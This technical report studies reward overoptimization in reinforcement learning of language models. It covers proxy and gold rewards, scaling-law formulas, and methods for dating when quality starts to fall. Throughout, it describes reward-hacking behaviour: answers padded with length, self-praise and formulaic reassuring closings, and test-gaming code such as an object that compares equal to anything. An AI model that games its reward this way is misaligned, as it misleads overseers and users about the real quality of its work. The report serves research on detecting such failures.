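# Surface-feature drift across reinforcement-learning checkpoints as an early warning of reward overoptimization

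## Proxy reward, gold reward and the features of a response

Reward overoptimization occurs when reinforcement learning keeps raising a language model's score after the real quality of its answers has begun to fall. Developers would like early warning of this decline, but measuring quality directly is slow and expensive. They could instead track simpler features, such as the length of answers, how many contain bulleted lists, or how often the same phrase recurs, and treat a marked change as a warning. Testing whether this works requires a few definitions.

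### Where the score comes from

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a model that can already produce passable answers. The model being trained is called the *policy*, and it defines a probability distribution over responses to any given prompt. At each step, the training program draws some prompts, samples several responses to each, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the program sampled 16 answers to each question, subtracted the group's mean score from each answer's score, and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then pushes up the probability of any answer that scores above the group's mean, whatever raised its score. One of DeepSeek's runs lasted 10,400 steps, long enough for small changes in a consistent direction to add up. Developers save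 copies of the policy during training, called *checkpoints*.

The scores themselves come from different places. For open-ended requests there is no answer key, and developers often begin with people, who read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, describes what happens next. Developers fit a second network, the *reward model*, which reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number r. They fit it so that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B comes out as

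P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

If a reward model gives two responses equal scores, it predicts that annotators are equally likely to prefer either one. A two-point lead means a predicted chance of about 88% that they prefer the higher-scoring response. Only the difference between scores matters, so a reward of 7 can't be interpreted on its own. Developers can replace annotators more directly with an *AI judge*, an existing language model that grades the responses, often against a written checklist. For mathematics and code, a program can check the final answer or run a set of tests.

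*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes all of these scores as lossy summaries of what developers want. A reward model reduces many context-dependent preferences to one number, which preserves cues that often accompanied human approval, such as an authoritative tone or neat formatting, better than it preserves accuracy. An AI judge adds the blind spots of another model. A program that checks final answers doesn't assess how the model reached them. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

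The *proxy reward* is the score that training raises, whether it comes from a reward model, an AI judge or an incomplete test suite. The *gold reward* is a separate score that training never uses. It represents true quality in an experiment, but is itself only a stand-in, hopefully a better one than the proxy. In experiments that Wang and colleagues survey, real quality at first improves along with the proxy, then declines while the proxy continues to climb. The *gold peak* is the checkpoint with the highest mean gold reward before the decline, and *overoptimization* is training past the point where a higher proxy reward stops bringing a higher gold reward.

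Overoptimization differs from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new examples of the same task. Lambert points out that an overoptimized model does get better at earning the proxy reward, even on new prompts. The problem is that the proxy reward is an imperfect measure of response quality.

The standard brake is a penalty on distance from the starting point. *KL divergence* measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved. To estimate it, one samples responses from the current policy and averages

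log p(response) − log q(response),

where p is the probability under the current policy and q the probability under the original model. If the two models agree everywhere, the result is zero. A response that has become eight times as probable contributes log 8, or about 2.1. Training then maximizes the reward minus some multiple of this quantity. Developers also watch it as a health check, but it is a single number with no direction in it. A policy that has become more accurate and a policy that has become more flattering can sit at the same distance from the start, and Wang and colleagues note that severe overoptimization happens even under strict KL limits.

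### An assistant that says more and more

In this report's running example, a company trains an assistant to answer health questions. The first checkpoint answers a question about headaches with one plain paragraph. A few hundred steps later, the answer has three paragraphs and a short list of warning signs, and readers like it better. Much later, it has headers, four lists, two disclaimers and a closing line about how thorough it is. The proxy reward is now at its highest, but readers prefer the second version.

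Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), at the data company Scale AI, reported a similar result in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model on medical questions, using an AI judge to check each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. Over training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Strong AI judges given the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges of the same class preferred the original model on 78.4% when asked only which answer was better. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness. Around 90% of the rubrics' weight was on items that reward an answer for containing something, which probably explains much of this pattern, although the evidence for that link is correlational. The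 "readers" here were also AI models, so the result is weaker evidence about human taste than the example of the assistant suggests, though all three judges, from three different companies, agreed on the direction.

### What one can count

A *surface feature* is a property that a program can compute from the text without judging its quality. A *feature trajectory* is the value of one feature plotted over successive checkpoints. The table lists the features that come up most often for the assistant, with a harmless reason each might change.

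| Feature | How to compute it | Innocent reason for a change |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Count tokens, the word fragments that the model reads and writes | Harder questions need more working |
| Formatting | Take the share of responses with a list or a header | Users asked for steps |
| Distinct-n | Divide the number of different n-word sequences by the number of all n-word sequences | Technical answers reuse their terms |
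| Repeated n-grams | Count n-word sequences that occur more than once in a response | The answer restates the question or quotes code |
| Hedging | Count phrases such as "it is important to note" or "may vary" | The model has stopped overclaiming |
| Self-praise | Count phrases such as "this comprehensive answer" | Few, though a genuine check of the work can look similar |

Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a text divided by the total number of n-word sequences. "The cat sat and the cat slept" contains six two-word sequences, of which five are different because "the cat" occurs twice, so its distinct-2 is 5/6, or 0.83. Long texts tend to score lower than short ones because common words recur. If the assistant's answers double in length, distinct-2 will usually fall even when the prose is no more repetitive, and anyone who plots both length and distinct-2 may count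 one change twice. Comparing passages of equal length avoids this problem.

The list includes stock openings such as "Certainly!", repetitiveness, hedging and excessive apology because Lambert names them among the signs of overoptimization in early chat models, and a program can count them all. It includes self-praise because models in training have produced wordy evaluations of their own answers that fool rubric graders, as Mahmoud and colleagues report from earlier work. A program can also count flattering phrases such as "you're right that", but it takes judgment to notice when an answer flatters the user by leaving out evidence against their opinion.

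Such features are attractive mostly for practical reasons. The training program has already generated the responses, so counting their tokens takes very little extra computation. Mahmoud and colleagues' own measure of exploitation, by contrast, requires three frontier models to grade the answers at every checkpoint. The features also need no quality labels, and anyone can check them by reading a few responses. Unlike KL divergence, they show the direction of a change, so a developer who sees twice as many lists knows where to look.

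Wang and colleagues grant that tracking length or formatting helps with known flaws, but they call the general approach "whack-a-mole", since each counter catches only the trick that somebody thought to count. That seems right about coverage, but it leaves open how early the counts change for known tricks, which still turn up regularly.

### Drift and harmful drift

Good training also changes these features, which is a bigger difficulty. DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model with rewards for correct final answers and for a simple output format. The responses grew steadily longer, and the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in the model's reasoning. A monitor for long answers and spreading stock words would have raised an alarm, even though accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Longer responses can be benign in preference training too. Lambert describes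 Starling Beta, a 2024 chat model whose responses got longer during training in a way that helped human raters, and which climbed ten places on a public leaderboard of human votes.

*Drift* is any lasting change in a feature from earlier checkpoints to later ones. *Harmful drift* is drift during a stretch of training in which gold reward falls. Some drift is neither good nor bad. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) rewarded a model for longer responses and got them, with roughly the same accuracy. Harmful drift can also be a decrease in a feature. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) rewarded only the correct label, and the model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50 and sometimes had no content.

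Drift can ruin a run without the proxy reward rising. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) reports a model that learned to wrap its database queries in explanatory prose. None of the first 400 training responses had this format and 391 of the last 400 did, while the judge's average score fell slightly. The final evaluation rejects this format, so the model scored 0.0%. Response length would have been a useful warning, though of a failure other than overoptimization.

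The two kinds of drift can follow each other within a single run. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested their medical checkpoints on HealthBench, a separate benchmark with its own rubrics. Average length rose from 2,067 to 3,400 characters while the score rose from 0.212 to 0.314. Then the score leveled off while length increased slightly further. A developer therefore can't tell from longer answers alone whether the score is still improving. Judges without a rubric also rated the final checkpoint's answers to the same questions slightly worse overall than the original model's, so whether the drift was harmful depends partly on which score one accepts as gold.

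### The question in testable form

A surface feature is a useful early warning if it changes before gold reward falls and remains stable when gold reward does not fall, because drift alone does not prove overoptimization.

Both halves matter, because either is trivial to satisfy alone. An alarm that sounds at step 1 of every run precedes every decline, and an alarm that never sounds is never false. Testing an alarm means fixing its rule in advance, for instance "sound the alarm when average length passes one and a half times its starting value", and then comparing the step at which it sounds with the step of the event. The *lead time* is the event's step minus the alarm's step. If the assistant's gold peak comes at step 400, an alarm at step 300 has a lead time of 100 steps, and an alarm at step 450 has one of −50.

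A surface feature does not have to cause a decline in quality to warn of it, but it has to change first, and it may not. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training failures, describes a run in which the share of held-out answers that exactly matched the reference had fallen from about 26.8% to 19.9% by step 1,000, with the reward at about 0.50. The log records a sharp increase in response length only at step 1,302. The team blamed length and doubled the maximum, but the collapse recurred because the fault was in the reward.

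Answering the second half of the question requires *control runs*, which are comparable training runs in which gold reward does not fall. There is some disagreement over how many to expect. Lambert calls overoptimization unavoidable when the reward is a learned model of human preference. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, treats the divergence of proxy and target as a possibility to measure, since the target can improve, stagnate or decline while the proxy rises. The survey's approach is better for testing an alarm because, even if every run would eventually go bad, many developers will stop before gold reward peaks.

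Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment is a good example of a control because they changed only the AI judge and kept the model, medical prompts and training settings the same. With a weak judge, the HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With a stronger judge, it reached 0.316 at step 450. A useful alarm would go off in the weak-judge run, preferably before step 200, but not in the stronger-judge run.

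Response length may well be a poor warning sign of overoptimization. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained models on legal and financial questions with a range of AI graders. With every grader, the average response grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, close to the cap, so a simple length alarm would have gone off in every run.

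## Building a synthetic gold reward and reading its curve

Testing an alarm requires knowing when quality began to fall, so many checkpoints must be scored. Human raters are expensive because neighboring checkpoints differ only slightly and each estimate needs many judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by using a large reward model instead. Their experiment at OpenAI is the founding one in this area, and several later groups copied its design.

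### The setup

1. Gao and colleagues took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had built for its InstructGPT models, and kept it fixed. Its score is the gold reward by definition.
2. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts. The gold model scored both answers, and the one with the higher score counted as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which the researchers held back 10% for validation.
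3. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. These are the proxies.
4. They optimized a policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against a single proxy.
5. They recorded the proxy reward, the gold reward and the KL divergence from the initial policy as optimization went on.

Like a reward model trained on human choices, the proxies learn only which of two answers won. Step 4 does not use the gold model.

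For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. They also tried *best-of-n sampling*, which involves no training of the policy. It draws n answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest proxy reward, so a larger n means stronger optimization. Its KL divergence follows directly from n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

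Taking the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL of about 5.9, and taking the best of 60,000 gives only about 10.

Because a reward model's scores have no fixed zero, Gao and colleagues shifted them so that the initial policy averages zero. They also rescaled the gold scores to have a variance of one, so a gold gain of 1 means an improvement of one standard deviation.

### Two formulas for the gold curve

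With both methods, mean gold reward rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues found that short formulas fit the gold curve well when they plotted it against d, the square root of KL divergence. For reinforcement learning the gain in gold reward is

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

and for best-of-n sampling it is

R(d) = d(α − βd).

The logarithm is natural. Roughly, α describes how much gold reward early optimization adds, and β describes how strongly further optimization reduces it. Each combination of method and proxy has its own α and β.

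The reinforcement-learning formula gives the position of the gold peak. Its slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. The peak is therefore at

d* = exp(α/β − 1).

At that point the bracket in the formula equals β, so the gold gain at the peak is βd*.

Suppose the health assistant's run has α = 1 and β = 0.4, which are invented numbers. The peak is at d* = exp(1.5), or about 4.5, which is a KL of about 20. The gain there is 0.4 × 4.5, or about 1.8. The gain is gone when log d = α/β, at a d of about 12.2. To turn these distances into training steps, one can use another of Gao and colleagues' observations. Without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If the assistant's gold peak is at step 400, the run looks like this:

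| Step (approx.) | d | KL | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 270 | 3 | 9 | 1.68 |
| 400 | 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 540 | 6 | 36 | 1.70 |
| 800 | 9 | 81 | 1.09 |
| 1,090 | 12.2 | 148 | 0 |

The curve is very flat near its peak. Between steps 270 and 540 the gold gain stays within about 0.11 of its maximum, so with noisy measurements the highest checkpoint could fall almost anywhere in that range. A late alarm is also less of a failure than its lead time suggests. An alarm at step 540 has a lead time of −140, but the policy has lost only about 5% of its gain by then. Under this formula the gain always falls to zero when d reaches e times its value at the peak, which takes about 2.7 times as many steps.

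The two formulas are easy to mix up, and doing so causes a large error. The best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/(2β), which is 1.25 for the same α and β, or a KL of about 1.6. A developer who applied it to the assistant's training run would expect the decline to begin around step 110.

The evidence for the best-of-n formula is stronger than for the reinforcement-learning one. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new part of the curve well. They chose the reinforcement-learning formula after trying several on their data, though it also extrapolated well when they fitted it only to the early part of a curve. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right near the start, because its slope there is infinite. A version with log(1 + d) fixes this but extrapolates substantially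 worse. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which eventually grows roughly in proportion to d.

The curves are also averages over many prompts, and the scores for single prompts are much less regular. For the test riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers according to a small proxy was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than that of the correct answer.

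### Why the gold reward falls at all

Noise in the proxy isn't enough to explain the fall in gold reward. Suppose the proxy reward is the sum of the gold reward and independent noise, each normally distributed. Choosing answers with high proxy reward then selects partly for high gold reward and partly for high noise. If the two have equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward on average, so gold reward rises more slowly than proxy reward but doesn't decline.

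The gold reward declines only if the proxy gets worse as the policy's answers become less like those in the proxy's training data. Gao and colleagues expect this to be the main source of the β term. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, a proxy may reward length without limit, and optimization then pushes the policy to lengths where longer is no longer better. They mention that policies in related experiments wrote very long answers where a short one would have been preferable.

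### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave higher gold rewards. In the reinforcement-learning runs, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy size, with only β shrinking as the proxy grew. β appears in an exponent in the formula for the peak, so a modest change in β moves the peak a long way. In the invented example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from a KL of 20 to a KL of 41 and raises the gain from 1.8 to 2.2. A rule such as "stop at a KL of 20" would therefore suit one proxy but stop training against another well before its peak.

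More comparison data also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but the coefficients didn't follow as clean a trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't improve the gold reward, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same too. The larger policy started at a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. It also moved a shorter KL distance in the same number of steps, so its gold reward would peak at a later step. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

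Gao and colleagues also tested a KL penalty. With it, the policy settled closer to its starting point, but the gold reward at any given KL distance was no better than without it, so the penalty worked like early stopping. The proxy reward at the same distance was higher, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. They warn that this result could depend heavily on their training settings, and they ran all their other experiments without the penalty.

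KL is also a poor scale for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning took far more KL than best-of-n sampling, both to raise the gold reward and to lower it. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

### The open reproduction

OpenAI's models were closed, but Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with public ones in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They found similar trends for proxy size and data. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and their proxies had 7 million to 1.3 billion. The 7-billion-parameter gold model came from AlpacaFarm, a public toolkit for simulating human feedback.

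Coste and colleagues' main change to the setup was adding label noise. Gao and colleagues' gold model gave consistent labels, but human annotators often disagree about a quarter of the time or more, so Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels in some runs. They found it difficult to see overoptimization in best-of-n sampling without this noise, even with 12,500 answers per prompt. Clean labels may therefore make a proxy look more robust than it would be with human data.

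They then tried to prevent the decline by training five proxies on identical data with different random seeds. They rewarded the policy with either the lowest of the five scores or the average score minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-n sampling, both methods removed overoptimization. With PPO they reduced it, and adding a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 removed the rest with no notable loss of performance. A single proxy needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to do the same, and the final gold reward was significantly lower. This is roughly what one would expect if a KL penalty works like early stopping, since a strong penalty would also prevent some of the improvement.

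In one test with noisy labels, Coste and colleagues extended PPO training to 10,000 steps, using an ensemble and a small penalty, and performance held up. Long runs like this would be good controls for an alarm, because the policy has plenty of time to change its style while gold reward stays high.

Used individually in best-of-n sampling, some of the five proxies led to overoptimization and others didn't, though they differed only in their random seed. The proxy with the highest validation loss, meaning the worst fit to held-out comparisons, did not lead to overoptimization. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss are equally robust. The newer result suggests that a developer can't use validation loss to tell which run will overoptimize.

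Coste and colleagues found that answers were very long and highly repetitive at the end of PPO training against a single proxy. One answer correctly named the airport closest to Seattle, then repeated several times that it was a major hub. The paper includes such samples only from the final policy, so they show that length and repetition accompany overoptimization in this setup, but not whether they appear before it.

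For PPO, they estimate KL by averaging half the squared log ratio of the two models' probabilities rather than the log ratio itself, so a KL of 20 in their plots may not be the same distance as a KL of 20 elsewhere.

### What later work confirmed, and other possible curves

The rising part of the curve now has a fairly simple explanation. The best of n draws from a bell curve is, for large n, about √(2 log n) standard deviations above average, and the KL of best-of-n sampling is about log n − 1. The gain therefore grows roughly with the square root of KL. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit of this kind that also includes the amount of data. In their model, the gain in gold reward can't exceed

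σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of gold reward, K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the data term, moving further from the start can't raise the limit.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As they increased the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold gain closely followed √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. √log M rises only from about 2.5 to 3.6 over that range, so each extra comparison adds less to the peak. This supplies the data law that Gao and colleagues couldn't find. But the limit levels off instead of falling, so it doesn't explain the decline. The experiments only selected or reweighted existing answers, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests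 with an actual training run to future work.

The rise and fall doesn't depend on using a reward model as gold. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports it for best-of-n sampling on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where quality is measured by the share of correct answers.

But an imperfect proxy doesn't always produce this pattern. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a simple counterexample. A proxy reward that is always exactly 3 points above the gold reward gets every score wrong but still ranks the answers perfectly, so optimizing it does no harm. The harm depends on whether the proxy's errors favor the answers that optimization makes more common.

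*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four shapes that the gold curve can take as optimization gets stronger: gold reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then rise. The paper illustrates the rise and fall with a proxy that agrees with gold everywhere except among its highest-scoring answers, where higher proxy scores mean lower quality. This proxy would look excellent on a random sample of answers, but disagreement on just the top 5% was enough to make untuned best-of-n sampling noticeably worse than a tuned version from about n = 50.

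Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that, for best-of-n and similar methods, the gold curve either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. They state it for any bounded gold reward, which seems too broad. Suppose an answer is good if its proxy score lies between the 40th and 60th percentiles or in the top 1%, and worthless otherwise. The chance of returning a good answer is 21% with one sample and 22% with two, falls to about 9% with eight, and then climbs to 63% with a hundred, so the curve turns twice. For best-of-n, the theorem's conclusion does hold if quality rises and then falls only once as the proxy score increases, which is plausible for many proxies but isn't guaranteed. The theorem also doesn't cover the path of an ordinary training run, so a dip in gold reward between two checkpoints doesn't prove that the peak has passed.

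The starting point doesn't determine the curve's shape either. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies a simplified mathematical model of training with a faulty checker. In its simulations, the checker at first accepts two thirds of responses, and the initial share of hacks is 0.3. Changing only the makeup of the rejected responses affected whether correctness declined after a brief improvement or was still rising at the end of the plotted run.

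A smaller decline doesn't necessarily mean a better result. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) looked for benchmarks that predict how useful a reward model will be in training. Benchmark designs that tracked the degree of overoptimization extremely closely were worse at predicting some kinds of downstream performance. They recommend using overoptimization as a tool for judging reward models, not as the end goal.

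### Three ways to obtain a gold reward

A larger reward model can score any answer to any prompt, so it gives a continuous curve even for open-ended tasks like the health assistant's. But it combines every kind of error in one number. If gold reward falls while answers become longer, more repetitive and more flattering, you can't tell from the curve which change caused the drop. The method also assumes that the gold model's mistakes are unimportant. A gold model that overrates long answers will give rising scores to a policy that pads its responses, and a correct alarm about length will then count as false. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to real settings. Aouad and colleagues took their gold model and proxies from different model families, which probably helps, though the proxies still learn from the gold model's labels.

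Researchers can instead build a known flaw into the proxy reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI judge's ordinary score as the gold reward and adds a bonus for one chosen feature, such as self-praise, to form the proxy. The researchers therefore know the cause of any exploitation and can count how often the policy's outputs receive the bonus. Two of the eight combinations of task and feature showed no reward hacking, so they could serve as controls, although more training might have produced it.

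This design assumes that the judge has no flaws of its own, but "unbiased" here means only that nobody has added a bonus to its score. It also assumes that one planted flaw behaves like the mix of weaknesses in a real judge. When the planted flaw rewards a visible feature of the text, such as a particular word, exploiting it makes that feature more common by construction, so an alarm based on surface features can detect it more easily than a flaw nobody chose.

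For programming tasks, a complete test suite can serve as the gold reward and an incomplete or exploitable one as the proxy. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) saw the gold pass rate peak at 0.49 near step 100 and fall to 0.12, while the proxy pass rate rose to 0.86. Using two suites also lets researchers classify each response. *SimHack* (2026) labels every sampled program as a hack, correct or other, so researchers can see the first few hacks before they are common enough to lower the average.

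This method assumes that the complete test suite catches every wrong program. SimHack's suites typically contain dozens of cases per problem, and a wrong program could still pass them all. The method also works only where a program can check the answer, which rules out most of what the health assistant does. Cheating on tests may also leave different traces in the text. In one of Beigi and colleagues' examples, the policy returns an object that evaluates as equal to whatever the test compares it with. Such a program can be short and tidy, so an alarm for growing length or repetition could easily miss it.

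## Dating the divergence and scoring a warning against it

An alarm's lead time depends on the event it is measured against. Researchers use at least three: the peak in gold reward, the first step at which the gap between proxy and gold reward passes a threshold, and the first step at which the policy commonly exploits the proxy. These events can be far apart in a single run, so the same alarm can be early for one and late for another.

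### Three dates for one run

Finding the gold peak takes only a gold score for each checkpoint. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics. Every 20 steps, they graded its answers to a separate set of medical questions with two AI judges. The judge that supplied the training reward gave the proxy score, and a stronger judge from another company gave the gold score. The gold judge cost about 20 times as much, so they used it only for periodic checks. Gold reward peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy climbed to 72%. By step 600, the policy was worse than at step 240.

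In the same run, the gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points. A threshold of 25 points would have dated the divergence to the start of training, when the policy was still improving. Yang and colleagues never interpret the size of the gap, because their gold judge isn't ground truth either. A judge that is always 20 points too strict adds 20 points to the gap at every checkpoint, but it can't make gold reward fall while proxy reward rises. They therefore rely on the direction of the two curves, and they grant that this doesn't rule out a gold judge whose errors change with the policy.

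Subtracting the starting gap removes a fixed bias, but the gap still widens whenever the proxy rises faster than gold, even while both are rising. The gold reward of the health assistant from the previous section peaks at step 400. If its proxy gain equals d, the square root of KL divergence, the gap passes 1 at about step 230, 2 at about step 340 and 3 at about step 430. The choice of threshold therefore moves the divergence date by up to about 200 steps, and nothing in the run favors one of these thresholds over the others.

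Researchers who can label individual responses often count exploits instead. *SimHack* dates the onset to the first step at which at least half of the sampled programs are hacks. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), a model counts as hacking once exploiting responses outnumber correct ones, so the threshold depends on the difficulty of the task. A hack rate of 11% is enough if the model solves 10% of the problems, but the rate has to reach 46% if it solves 45%. A model also counts as hacking if its share of correct answers falls below half of the original model's.

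Beigi and colleagues use a lower threshold, a hack rate of at least 25% at two consecutive evaluations. They count a program as a hack if its proxy score is at least 0.8 and its gold score is below 0.1. In their main run, the gold pass rate peaked near step 100, but sustained hacking by this definition began only near step 164. The hack rate was still about 40% at step 180, so *SimHack*'s definition would give an even later date. The delay is partly because, between the peak and step 164, more programs passed the proxy tests but only some of the gold tests. These programs scored badly on the gold tests but did not count as hacks.

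An alarm at step 130 of that run would have a lead time of 34 steps relative to sustained hacking but −30 steps relative to the gold peak, because the policy was already getting worse by then. The gold peak matters more to a developer who wants to keep the best checkpoint. The exploitation onset is often easier to date, because a steeply climbing hack rate crosses any reasonable threshold within a few steps, while a gold curve can be flat around its peak.

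The onset of divergence also varies between runs of the same recipe. *SimHack* ran each of eight training recipes ten times with different random seeds. When the median onset of five runs was used to predict the median of the other five, the average error was about 24%. For a typical onset at step 400, this is nearly 100 steps, so the lead time in one run is a poor guide to the lead time in the next. If a run never reached the threshold, *SimHack* set its onset to the last training step. This is reasonable for comparing recipes but not for testing an alarm, because every false alarm in such a run would get a positive lead time before an event that never happened.

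### CHERRL's planted flaws

In most experiments the researchers don't know in advance which weakness of the proxy the policy will exploit. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in the planted-flaw experiment from the previous section, which they call CHERRL, for Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two tasks: VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, and HealthBench. One AI judge grades each answer against a rubric, which gives the *clean reward*. Another judge checks only for the planted feature and returns b = 1 if it is present and b = 0 if not. The policy trains on

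proxy reward = clean reward + α × b,

where α is the size of the bonus, 0.5 in the main experiments. The clean reward runs from 0 to 1, so the bonus is worth as much as half of the rubric.

The planted features are particular words or stock phrases, a warm closing tone, self-praise, and a rigid format. Each run has only one, which makes eight runs across the two tasks. Wang and colleagues date the onset of exploitation from two curves. One is the average gap between proxy and clean reward over all outputs at step t:

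G(t) = mean of (proxy reward − clean reward).

The other is the prevalence of the shortcut among outputs with a proxy reward of at least 0.99:

M(t) = 100 × (high scorers with the shortcut) / (all high scorers).

A program checks each output for the shortcut by matching text patterns, so M(t) doesn't rely on the bonus judge to detect it. Wang and colleagues leave M(t) undefined at any step with fewer than 20 high-scoring outputs.

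Suppose the health assistant writes 200 answers at one step and 40 of them earn the 0.5 bonus. Then G is 0.5 × 40/200, or 0.10. If 50 answers score at least 0.99 and 15 of those contain the shortcut, M is 30%. M tends to overstate how common the shortcut is among all answers, because the bonus lets an answer reach 0.99 with a clean reward of only 0.49.

Turning these curves into a date takes five steps:

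1. Smooth both curves by averaging each training step with the two before it and the two after it.
2. Choose a gap threshold of 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12 and a prevalence threshold of 15%, 20%, 25% or 30%. There are 12 such pairs.
3. For each pair, find the earliest training step at which both smoothed curves meet their thresholds.
4. Take the most frequent of the 12 results as the reference onset, choosing the earlier one in a tie.
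5. Report the earliest and latest of the 12 results as an interval around it.

The smoothing uses two later steps, which is fine for dating the divergence in a finished run, but an alarm that operates during training would have to wait for those steps.

Six of the eight runs showed exploitation:

| Task | Planted feature | Reference onset | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Polite or reassuring closings | 68 | 68–79 |
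| HealthBench | A stock closing such as "feel free" | 91 | 91–95 |
| VerInstruct | Words such as "empower" | 116 | 115–161 |
| VerInstruct | A rigid three-part format | 301 | 301–443 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 |

No exploitation appeared with the tone bonus on VerInstruct or the format bonus on HealthBench, where proxy and clean reward stayed fairly close. In the other runs, exploitation began at different points, partly because some shortcuts occur with good answers more often than others, which the next section discusses.

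The intervals are useful because some onsets are much sharper than others. On HealthBench, all 12 threshold pairs place the start of self-praise within six steps of each other. In the VerInstruct format run, the onsets differ by up to 142 steps, so an alarm at step 350 is 49 steps late by the reference onset but 93 steps early by the strictest thresholds. The reference onset is the earliest candidate in five of the six runs, so lead times measured against it will look short, which is probably the safer error.

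### What CHERRL's onset measures

The two curves are less independent than they look, because G and M both measure how common the shortcut is. The proxy differs from the clean reward only by the bonus, so G(t) is α times the share of outputs that earn it. With α at 0.5, the gap thresholds correspond to 16%, 20% or 24% of outputs having the planted feature. Neither curve measures whether the clean reward has fallen, so CHERRL's reference onset marks the start of exploitation rather than a gold peak.

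The distinction matters because the clean reward in some of the six runs leveled off instead of declining. The original model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and training without a bonus raised this to 47.4. The runs with the stock closing and the reassuring tone ended at 44.4 and 43.2, slightly above the original model, while the self-praise run ended at 36.1. Quality in the two milder runs may still have peaked partway through training, but the main harm seems to be that they improved less than the run without a bonus. On VerInstruct, by contrast, all three runs with exploitation ended between 23.7 and 27.3 on IFBench, an instruction-following benchmark, below the original model's 31.7.

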